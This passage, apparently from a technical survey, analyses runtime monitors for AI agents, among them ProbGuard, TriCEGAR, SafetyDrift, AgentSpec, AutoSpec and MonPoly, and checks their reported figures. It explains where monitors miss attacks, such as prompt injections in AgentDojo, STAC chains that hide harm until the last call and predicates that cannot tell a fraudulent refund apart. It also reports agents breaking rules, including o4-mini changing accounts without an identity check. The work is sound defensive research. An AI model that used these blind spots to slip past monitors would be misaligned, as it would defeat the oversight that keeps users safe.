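The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

The left turn shows why the threshold matters. For a slow-moving car, the chain gives a collision risk of 47.15% when no other road user has priority and 56.78% when another vehicle does, so the probabilities of staying safe are about 0.53 and 0.43. The monitor would trigger in both states with θ = 0.7 and only in the second with θ = 0.5. With θ = 0.3, it would trigger in neither, only in a more dangerous state.

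Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chains. The training scenarios may also contribute. They came from a tool that generates traffic violations, so the learned chains could overestimate the risk of ordinary driving.

The false-alarm rate of 0% is also uncertain because the safe runs came from six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, no false alarms in six tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, by the same calculation as for clean runs in invariant mining.

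### What the PAC guarantee requires

Wang and Wei also analyze how many runs are necessary for a formal guarantee. A learned chain is probably approximately correct (PAC) if its estimate P̂ of the probability of staying safe is close to the true value P with high confidence:

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

They use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the estimate has to be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a single probability with an observed frequency p̂, this requires

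n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²]

The expression in square brackets is at most 1/4, so the requirement is at most 200 × 3.69 × 1/4, or about 185 runs.

A guarantee for all rules of a certain class is harder, because small errors in individual transitions can add up. Suppose that at each step a car has a 99.998% chance of staying in the same state, a 0.001% chance of finishing safely and a 0.001% chance of breaking a rule. The probability that it eventually breaks a rule is then 50%. If the learned chain puts the chance of finishing safely at 0.0015% and the chance of breaking a rule at 0.0005%, each is off by only 0.0005 percentage points, but the predicted probability of a violation falls to 25%.

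The conditioning number B measures this amplification, and the number of visits required to each state grows with the square of B. B was between 1 and 481 for the household chains, but between ten million and a hundred million for the driving chains, where the car usually stays in the same state from one step to the next. Wang and Wei therefore drop the smoothing for driving and accept a guarantee that covers only the rule they are monitoring.

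| Domain | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| Household, with smoothing | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving, without smoothing | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

None of the tested monitors therefore had the guarantee, as Wang and Wei acknowledge. They wanted to test whether a monitor with little training data could still be useful. For comparison, the standard Hoeffding inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for the share of safe runs. With 30 runs (n = 30) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 25 percentage points.

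Estimates for rare states are even less reliable. In the stove example, 30 runs would include only about five absences from the kitchen, and whether the monitor intervenes would depend on those five.

A monitor can handle this uncertainty by using a range for each probability. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this for autonomous systems such as vehicles and aircraft. Its monitor assumes the highest risk the ranges allow. If the robot's probability of returning to the kitchen is between 0.3 and 0.7, its probability of staying safe while away is between 0.27 and 0.67, and a cautious monitor would use 0.27. These ranges would show when 30 runs are not enough, but they would probably also cause more false alarms.

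### A missing predicate

More data cannot correct a bad choice of predicates. Suppose the robot always returns in time from its first absence. By its second absence, the instruction to watch the stove has dropped out of the text the language model can read, so the robot never returns in time. The probabilities in the kitchen are the same as before.

The robot leaves at least once in 1/7 of runs and leaves a second time in 1/49. Seven out of every eight absences are therefore first absences, which are safe. But the predicates don't distinguish first absences from second ones, so ProbGuard learns that the robot returns with a probability of 7/8. The equations then give the following values:

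| Situation | Estimated probability of staying safe | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| in kitchen, no absence yet | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| first absence | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| second absence | 0.86 | 0 |

With θ = 0.7, the monitor never intervenes, even though every second absence ends in a violation. More runs would not change this. The estimate for the whole run would be correct, because 98% of runs are safe. The error appears only when the monitor uses the chain in the middle of a run, as ProbGuard is designed to do.

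A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, but in the stove example it also depends on whether the robot has left before. Adding the predicate "has already left once" would solve this, but someone has to think of it. The PAC guarantee limits errors from having too few runs, and it assumes that the real system is a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei list this assumption as a threat to their results.

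Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, found that real agents' runs also have this kind of memory. They grouped an agent's states into five risk levels and predicted the next level. Their predictions were right 75.3% of the time using only the current level, 81.6% when they added the previous level, and 83.6% when they added the one before that. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters. However, a monitor that used the current and previous levels caught no more violations than one that used only the current level.

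A team can test for such memory before relying on a chain. TraceToChain, a tool that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces, groups similar steps into states automatically and then runs two tests:

- It compares the chain with a model that also remembers the previous state, with a penalty for the additional parameters.
- It compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts.

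The step-count comparison rejected the chain on none of the 15 synthetic datasets in which the next state depended on the previous two, while the comparison with the larger model rejected it on all of them. A chain can therefore predict the length of successful runs well and still have the wrong structure. If either test fails, the remedy is to split the data, choose different features or use a richer model.

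The comparison with the larger model would still miss the problem with the stove. The robot is always in the kitchen before an absence, so including one more previous state doesn't show whether the robot has left before. TraceToChain also has not yet been shown to work on raw runs from benchmarks such as τ-bench, because the tests used synthetic traces.

### Learning the predicates from traces

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that an expert doesn't have to choose the states. It records an agent's variables at each tool call and builds a decision tree from them. Each branching point is a predicate, such as "more than zero files written", and each leaf is a state.

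TriCEGAR chooses the predicates that best predict the next tool call. It measures the uncertainty about this call as entropy H, in bits, and selects the predicate with the largest information gain:

gain = H(before the split) − weighted average of H(after the split)

Suppose we have eight records from the shop, and the next call is verify_identity in four and issue_refund in the other four, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the customer's identity is already verified in exactly the four records that lead to a refund, splitting on "identity verified" removes all uncertainty, and the gain is 1 bit.

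Now suppose the customer asks for more than the order total in four of the eight records, two of which lead to a verification and two to a refund. Splitting on "request exceeds order total" then has a gain of zero, so TriCEGAR would ignore it. But the danger is that the agent doesn't act differently in these cases. The tree is good at finding what influences the agent, which is not always what matters for safety. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead predict whether a run will eventually violate a rule, but this would require labeled runs.

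TriCEGAR also differs from ProbGuard in using a Markov decision process, which leaves the choice of tool open and assigns probabilities only to the results of each choice. A program called Storm calculates the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. In the stove example, the lowest probability of failure is zero, because the robot could stay in the kitchen. A warning based on this value would come only when failure was already hard to avoid even with the best choices.

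The second part of the plan is to refine the tree when it is too coarse. If Storm finds a path to failure that no recorded run has followed, TriCEGAR is meant to split a state on that path. This could help in the example of the shop's two safe routes, where the last-activity automaton also accepted a refund without an identity check. Splitting the state after get_order by whether the agent has verified the customer would remove that path.

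But a path missing from the logs may still be possible, so ProbGuard uses smoothing to keep unseen transitions in the model, whereas TriCEGAR gives them a probability of zero. Koohestani and colleagues point out that their check covers only recorded behavior.

The refinement step does not exist yet. The first version builds the tree and the model, and it can flag unusually improbable runs. Koohestani and colleagues tested it on 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous sequences of file operations, generated by a program. It detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but the ratio check caused many false alarms. They suspect that some states were too broad, the problem that refinement is supposed to solve.

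### Three fixed dimensions of risk

SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, uses the same states for every task. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). The first two levels can only rise. This gives 60 states, and 12 hand-written rules reduce them to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

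For example, an agent has to summarize customer feedback and send it to an outside address:

| Action | Data | Tool | Can be undone? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read customer emails | sensitive | read-only | yes | mild |
| save notes to a file | sensitive | file writing | partly | mild |
| send the summary | sensitive | network | no | violated |

Each action might look harmless by itself, but together they could leak customers' data. The fixed levels make this visible without task-specific predicates. But the classifier checks which tools and files the agent uses, not what it writes, so the last step counts as a violation even if the agent has removed all personal details. In the shop, a correct refund made after the agent views the customer's sensitive data would also count as a violation if the refund tool uses the network and the payment is irreversible. The levels cannot express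 the identity rule.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and estimated the transitions between the five levels. In the resulting chain, every agent eventually commits a violation because there is no state for finishing a task. Only about 52% of the recorded runs contained a violation. The monitor therefore uses the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps, such as five.

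Over five steps, the chain gives a higher risk from "mild" (46.3%) than from "critical" (29.5%) because it mixes different kinds of tasks. Mild states were especially common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all categories. The task category is thus another missing predicate, which Dhodapkar and Pishori add by learning a separate chain for each category.

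On 72 test runs, the resulting monitor caught 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with an 11.8% false alarm rate. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with a 38.2% false alarm rate. The comparison favors SafetyDrift because violations are defined by the same 12 rules that the monitor uses, while the language model had to infer what they count as a violation.

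The category alone explains most of the result:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| data handling | 100 | 80 |
| system administration | 90 | 4 |
| debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that flagged every run in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) across all 357 runs and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). This is practically the same as SafetyDrift's performance on the test runs, and the warning would come before the agent's first step. As with the failure predictors that learned to recognize hard tasks, a better test would compare safe and unsafe runs of the same task.

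## AutoSpec: correcting incomplete rules from labelled traces

ProbGuard estimates the risk that an agent will break a safety rule, but someone has to write the rule first, and such rules are often too strict or too lenient. For example, a rule against deleting files stops an agent from clearing out temporary ones, while a rule against one deletion command misses the others. AutoSpec corrects these rules using recorded runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It starts from rules written by experts in AgentSpec, a language for restricting what agents may do.

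### Trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as an agent being about to call a certain tool. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule fires only if all of them are true. The enforcement is the response: stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. One of their examples is for an agent that can send money:

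- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer
- check: the recipient is not a family member
- enforce: ask the user for confirmation

If a user tells the agent to send 100 dollars to her son Bob, the transfer goes through. If the agent mistakenly picks a new colleague named Bob instead, she gets a chance to stop the transfer.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For code, they used RedCode-Exec, a collection of dangerous programming tasks in 25 categories, and report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Their table lists 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the task asked for. They judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

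A household robot with AgentSpec completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system obeyed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios. For code, checking the predicates took about 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the agent took 25 seconds.

However, Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. These results show that the language can express useful rules, but a team writing rules before deployment doesn't know what will go wrong. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied expert AgentSpec rules to household traces they had labeled themselves. The rules missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces.

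### The repair loop

AutoSpec uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and uses each failure to improve the next proposal. The labeled traces provide the check. Each label covers a whole trace, because a reviewer may know that a run went wrong without knowing which step caused it. AutoSpec counts a trace as flagged if any rule fires on any of its events. Each round has five steps:

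1. Replay the labeled traces through the current rules.
2. Collect the mistakes, which are the false alarms and the unsafe traces that no rule flagged (misses).
3. Find predicates that separate the misses from the false alarms.
4. Use these predicates to create edited versions of the rules.
5. Replay the traces through each version and keep the one with the highest F1. Ties go to the version with higher precision, then fewer remaining mistakes, then fewer rules.

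The loop ends when F1 reaches a target, when no edit improves the rules or after a fixed number of rounds. AutoSpec has four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Before | After | The rules fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| add conjunct | A | A and B | less often |
| add exception | A | A and not B | less often |
| add branch | A | A or B | more often |
| relax | A and B | A | more often |

For example, a rule against deleting files might get an exception for temporary files and then a branch for a deletion command that the original predicate doesn't recognize.

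The hard part is choosing the predicates. With 24 of them, each of which can appear in a rule as it is, negated or not at all, there are 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, possible conditions for a single rule. AutoSpec narrows the choice with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Given background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, the solver looks for a hypothesis H such that

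B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ and for no e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". In AutoSpec, the background facts state which predicates are true at each event of each trace. The misses are the positive examples and the false alarms are the negative ones. The solver, ILASP, returns the shortest condition that covers every miss and no false alarm. AutoSpec treats the predicates in this condition only as suggestions and uses the replay in step 5 to judge each edit.

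### Two repairs to a network rule

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that flags every network call, tested on 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms from package managers, which routinely download software. It adds an exception for them, which raises precision to 0.75.

In the second round, it finds a missed script that steals credentials. The script reaches the network through a separate process, so the predicate for network calls stays false. AutoSpec adds a branch that fires if code reads credentials and contacts an external host. The published details imply these counts, assuming that the branch causes no new false alarms:

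| Rules | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| network call | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| with the exception | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| with the exception and the branch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

So three false alarms remain at the end, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as precise.

The example could also produce an overly broad rule. In the small table of facts that Ma and colleagues provide, "reads credentials" alone separates the missed script from the false alarms. A solver that looks for the shortest condition would choose it, and the new rule would flag every script that logs in to a service. AutoSpec would detect this mistake only if the labeled traces included a harmless script that logs in.

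The script also reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. An AutoSpec rule fires only when all its predicates are true at the same event, so the new branch would miss the script that it was meant to catch. The past-time operator "once" would solve this:

contacts external host and once reads credentials

Like the shop's identity rule, this needs one bit of memory. Ma and colleagues point out that a predicate can include such history, and leave temporal operators for future work. Their code traces average only 1.4 events, so the experiment hardly tests rules that span several steps.

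### Results on 291 traces

The code dataset has 91 unsafe traces from RedCode-Exec and 100 safe traces that Ma and colleagues generated with GPT-5.1-Codex. The household dataset has 100 traces, 52 of them unsafe, from SafeAgentBench, which ProbGuard also used. One baseline is a language model that classifies each trace after seeing ten labeled examples.

| Domain | Method | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
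|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | expert rules | 1 | 31 | 0.698 |
| Code | language model | 12 | 0 | 0.813 |
| Code | AutoSpec without logic programming | 26 | 0 | 0.480 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 0.980 |
| Household | expert rules | 35 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Household | language model | 4 | 9 | 0.881 |
| Household | AutoSpec without logic programming | 26 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Household | AutoSpec | 3 | 4 | 0.933 |

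The expert rules were too broad for the code traces and too narrow for the household traces. Their starting F1 of 0.493 on the household traces is low, since flagging all 100 of them would give 0.68.

Logic programming made a large difference. In a separate test on code, AutoSpec started from a minimal rule that never fired and reached 0.98. Without logic programming, it ranked predicates by how many traces they covered and got stuck at 0.20 after two rounds. In the household test, it reached 0.933 with logic programming and 0.758 without. Allowing only one edit at a time lowered the result on code to 0.72, because some repairs need an exception and a new branch at the same time. The full search took 20 seconds or less on a laptop.

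Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations. The practitioners rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for how easy they would be to improve, and the language model 2.73. This is an advantage of symbolic rules, because a reviewer can change one exception without affecting unrelated decisions.

### Do the numbers add up?

The household numbers contradict Ma and colleagues' statement that the main results come from traces AutoSpec did not use to repair the rules. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces with a recall of 0.327, which implies 35/(1 − 0.327) = 52 unsafe traces in the test. The other three rows imply the same total, and the whole dataset has only 52 unsafe traces. If all of them were in a separate test set, AutoSpec would have had no missed unsafe traces to learn from. The F1 of 0.933 is also identical to the one reported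 for the traces used in the repair, so it very probably measures how well the rules fit those traces.

In the code results, the figures for all three comparison methods imply 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's two false alarms and precision of 0.960 imply 48. Either AutoSpec's row comes from different traces or one of its numbers is wrong. The discrepancy has little effect on F1, which would be 0.974 with 38 unsafe traces and two false alarms, compared with the reported 0.980. But the reported F1, too, is identical to the result on the traces used in the repair, which makes the comparison with the other methods unreliable.

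The safe code traces may also be too easy. Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1-Codex to write harmless versions of the unsafe tasks that would not trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from these predicates, so the safe traces were less likely to trigger the rules than ordinary code, which often deletes files or sends requests. The expert rules still flagged 31 of the safe traces. The precision of 0.960 is therefore weak evidence of the false alarm rate in normal use, but recall does not depend on the safe traces.

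The transfer test is better evidence. Here AutoSpec repaired the rules on a random 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%:

| Domain | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Household | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.842 |

The household test had about 30 traces. The figures best fit AutoSpec catching 16 of 18 unsafe traces and flagging 4 of 12 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 33%. Its F1 of 0.842 on this test is far above the expert rules' F1 on the whole dataset, but below the language model's 0.881 there. AutoSpec may therefore be no more accurate than the language model on household tasks, though its rules are easier to inspect and need almost no compute to run.

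For code, the best-fitting counts are 22 of 24 unsafe traces caught and no false alarms on about 33 safe ones. By the same calculation as for clean runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 9%, even on safe traces as easy as these.

A random split also puts similar traces on both sides. RedCode-Exec has 25 risk categories, and the dataset contains up to four traces from each. For a test trace from a category with four, there is a 97% chance that the repair used at least one of the other three. The test therefore covers new examples of known risks but hardly any new kinds of risk. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that keeps near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in the same set, uses one set to propose changes, and uses only other sets to decide whether to accept them.

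### Missing rules and missing predicates

A rule set can be incomplete because nobody has written a rule for some danger. AutoSpec can fill this gap if it has a suitable predicate and a labeled run that shows the danger, as in the example of the stolen credentials. But its edits never change a rule's trigger. If the shop adds the tool issue_store_credit and no rule has a trigger for it, AutoSpec cannot create one, however many bad runs people label. (*AgentGuard* (2026), a method for coding agents, instead derives its rules from reviewed failures.)

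Adding rules cannot make up for a missing predicate. Suppose the shop's only predicates are "identity verified" and "refund exceeds order total". In one run, the agent refunds a customer to the original card. In another, it sends the same amount to a card number that a fraudster supplied after passing the identity check. Both predicates have the same values at every step of the two runs, so any rule built from them fires on both runs or on neither, and each of the four edits leaves at least one run misclassified.

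The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the number of mistakes for any number of runs. If eight safe and three unsafe runs have the same predicate values, every rule set misclassifies at least three of them. To do better, someone has to add a predicate such as "refund goes to the original card".

Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain at the end of the loop to find missing predicates. Seven mistakes remained in the household test, but missing predicates may not explain all of them. AutoSpec ran out of rounds while F1 was still rising, so more search might have corrected some.

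### Missing labels

AutoSpec relies on people to label runs, and in practice they mostly label what they happen to see. Ma and colleagues propose collecting labels when users approve or reject borderline tool calls. If users are asked for approval only when a rule fires, they will report nearly all false alarms but few misses.

Suppose 100 runs are unsafe. The rules flag 60 of them, and users confirm all 60. Users also report 4 of the other 40. Recall on the labeled runs is 60/64, or 94%, but true recall is 60%. AutoSpec would then have many false alarms to fix and few misses, so most of its edits would make the rules more lenient.

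Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *LiSA*. They assume that users report mistakes only occasionally, and that some reports are wrong or reflect personal preferences. LiSA stores lessons from these reports as text for a language model, and relies on a general lesson only after enough evidence supports it. A team can also look for misses directly. In *Persona Guardrail*, a stronger model judges unlabeled interactions without seeing the monitor's decisions. Independent reviewers then examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

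Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, apply the idea of waiting for evidence to formal rules. A language model proposes changes to the rules, and a program rejects any version in which one rule allows an event that another refuses. Even then, a rule takes effect only if its estimated error rate is low enough. If s labeled events support the rule and c contradict it, the error rate q has the distribution

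q ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

where α₀ and β₀ describe the assumption before any evidence. VEPA compares a high quantile of this distribution with a limit. With α₀ = β₀ = 1 and a 95% quantile, a rule with one supporting event and no contradictions could have an error rate of up to 78%. It takes 28 supporting events to bring this below 10%. The branch for stolen credentials, which rests on one script, would therefore have to wait. This protects users from hasty rules but also delays protection against rare dangers.

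Nguyen and colleagues score each batch of events before VEPA receives any labels for it, which avoids the main problem with AutoSpec's results. On a mixture of three safety benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 of about 0.86, averaged over allowed and refused events. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. Removing the check for contradictory rules lowered F1 by 0.13, and letting every rule take effect immediately lowered it by 0.03. Like AutoSpec, VEPA has difficulty when the fixed set of fields it uses to describe events lacks an important distinction. A language model fills in some of these fields and can make mistakes.

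### Rules from prompts and documents

A written policy can supply rules that no run has tested. The shop's policy states the 500-dollar refund limit, which Daikon could not infer from ten recorded refunds. *ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by type of action, so it needs to check only the relevant ones.

A rule can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. On the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o (2024) produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only about a quarter of the time. These figures don't directly apply to safety rules in temporal logic. For temporal logic, the survey reports valid syntax in over 90% of cases, but it found no study in which the meaning was wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

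Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of risks, with a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the household robot, they report 95.56% as both the precision and the share of risky cases caught, but also a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures conflict and the true detection rate is unclear.

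The failures show what labeled traces could and could not correct:

- A rule about deleting configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. A new branch could extend it.
- A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. An exception could fix this.
- A rule about objects on a stove allowed a kettle full of wine. This needs a predicate for what is in the kettle.

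*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Language models then judge whether a run followed those rules, without translating them into logic. The extraction prompt allows only rules that the source explicitly states. For an airline agent on τ²-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its steps.

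The evaluation covered 424 customer-service runs by three models. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Most of the violations in Claude's runs (449 of 723) involved writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which rarely matters to the customer. More seriously, o4-mini made account changes seven times without first completing a required identity check.

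Sharma and colleagues manually checked a small sample of AgentPex's results on telecom runs. All 13 flagged violations they examined were real, but with so few checked, up to 21% of such flags could still be wrong. They examined only two results without a violation, so the share of violations that AgentPex misses is unknown. Nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the instructions, while the tenth left out the condition under which it applied. A monitor using that rule would raise false alarms until someone added the condition, a kind of repair that AutoSpec automates.

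AgentPex takes 139 seconds on average to judge a run and costs about 2 cents per run. This is cheap enough for reviewing finished runs but too slow for approving each tool call. A team could use these reviews to label runs for AutoSpec, as long as people check a sample of the labels. Otherwise, AutoSpec would adapt the rules to the language model's labelling mistakes.

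## Replaying AgentDojo and STAC: missing timestamps and approvals

An AutoSpec rule tests its predicates at a single event, but a payment may be dangerous because of something that happened many steps earlier, such as where the agent found the account number. Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules about such history in metric first-order temporal logic. They replayed recorded runs from three public collections through an unmodified version of MonPoly, a monitor for this logic. The rules flagged most attacks but also many harmless runs, largely because the recordings lack the approvals and timestamps that the rules refer to.

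### Variables and time limits

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds two things to the past-time logic of the refund rules. Variables stand for data such as a file or an account number, so a rule can demand approval for the same file that the agent deletes. Time intervals limit how long ago an earlier event may have happened. Here are three rules, with ∀ meaning "for every":

| Rule in words | Formula |
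|---|---|
| The agent deletes an object only after someone has approved its deletion | always ∀a (delete(a) → once approved(a)) |
| The agent transfers money only to a known payee | always ∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)) |
| The agent exports a record only if consent for it is less than 24 hours old | always ∀o (export(o) → once[0, 24h) consent(o)) |

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that the interval limits the difference between two events' timestamps. The formula "once[0, 24h) φ" is true at an event if φ was true at that event or at an earlier one whose timestamp is less than 24 hours older. The round bracket excludes a difference of exactly 24 hours.

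With variables, the single bit of the identity monitor becomes a table. For the deletion rule, a monitor keeps the set A of all objects approved so far, and at each event it does two things:

1. A ← A ∪ {objects approved at this event}
2. report every object deleted at this event that is not in A

Suppose a user approves the deletion of one file, and the agent deletes two:

| Event | A afterwards | Report |
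|---|---|---|
| approval for draft.txt | draft.txt | none |
| deletion of draft.txt | draft.txt | none |
| deletion of budget.xlsx | draft.txt | budget.xlsx |

A one-bit monitor would have missed the second deletion, just as it missed a refund to a second, unverified customer.

MonPoly takes the rule in negated form, "delete(a) and not once approved(a)", and lists every value of a that makes it true. This list of violations is always finite because an event contains finitely many deletions. The original form would not work because it is also true for every object the agent does not delete, and there are infinitely many possible objects.

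The set A never shrinks. Basin and colleagues say that MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the log in the worst case. With a time limit, a monitor for the consent rule can discard each consent after 24 hours. Memory is hardly a concern yet for agents' logs. Kekatos and colleagues measured memory use of 8 to 14 megabytes and speeds of at least 52,000 events per second. In a case study at Google, MonPoly checked more than 26 billion events after the researchers had split the logs into slices.

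### Three collections of recorded runs

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 user tasks in four suites: office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and uses prompt injection, which places the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return, such as an email. Code then checks from the final state of the simulated accounts whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Researchers still use AgentDojo, though *StepGuard* (2026) also tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows.

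Kekatos and colleagues mainly used AgentDojo's recordings of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. These include 6,680 runs with an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 runs without an attack.

In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the user is the attacker. *STAC* contains 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call is harmful. In one example, the attacker asks the agent first to compress an important document, then to delete the original, and finally to clear out all compressed files. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. Li and colleagues generate the earlier conversation automatically, after checking that its tool calls work, and a real agent handles only the final step. *STAC* contains no harmless runs, so it cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate.

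*R-Judge* (2024) is a set of human-labeled agent records, originally made to test whether language models recognize risks. Kekatos and colleagues used 571 records, 301 of them unsafe.

### What five generic rules caught

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules with the same structure as the deletion rule. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
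- switching off a protection;
- paying or transferring money;
- sending or sharing data;
- operating a device or changing its settings.

The keyword mapping assigns tools to these classes by name and discards their arguments. The variable in these tests therefore identifies only the run, not the file or payee, so any earlier approval in the run satisfies the rule. The table shows how often at least one of the five rules fired.

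| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, final step of each attack chain | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The low figure for R-Judge shows a limit of the whole approach. Most of its unsafe records involve harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, where the harm is in the text and the sequence of tool calls looks ordinary. About 29% of the STAC cases also fall into categories like these.

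The AgentDojo results varied by model. Across the 22 sets of recordings without a defense, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

On STAC, three other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 chains as MonPoly: the team's own program; DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm; and VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's algorithm with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved such a monitor correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. The agreement is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formula correctly, but all four monitors read the same translated log, so it is no evidence that the formula or the keyword mapping was right.

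### When the alarms came

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, and in the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

The early alarms are weaker evidence of attack detection than they seem, because a rule can fire on a call the user requested. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an email in the inbox tells it to make a second payment. If the agent pays the bill first, the payment rule fires on the user's own payment. This counts as a warning before the attack, even though the rule would have fired without an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,012 early alarms were on calls that belonged to the attack.

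On STAC, a rule first fired at the last step in 61.5% of chains and earlier in only 11.8%. This is because the chains are designed to look harmless until the last call.

### Why the rules recognize only risky actions

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. "Once approved(a)" is therefore always false, and the violation formula gets shorter:

delete(a) and not once approved(a) = delete(a)

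The rule now fires on every deletion. The same happens to the other four rules, so the temporal part of the logic contributes nothing to the 70.1%. Kekatos and colleagues say this and conclude that a keyword filter on tool names would have given the same verdicts.

The differences between suites confirm it:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
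| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking suite, the user and the attacker usually both want to move money, so the rules flag nearly everything. In the travel suite, few calls send money or data, and the rules miss most attacks.

The alarms on harmless runs point to real rule violations, such as the unverified refund to an honest customer. But a bank could not use a monitor that flags four out of five ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the generic rules only to choose runs for human review.

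### Two payments with the same three calls

The known-payee rule makes better use of the logic. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate it with two banking runs that consist of the same calls in the same order:

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | an invoice from a supplier | an email with an injected payment request |
| get_transactions | past payments, including some to the supplier | the same past payments |
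| send_money | to the supplier's account | to an account that is not among the past payments |
| Payment needs approval | alarm | alarm |
| Payee must be known | no alarm | alarm |

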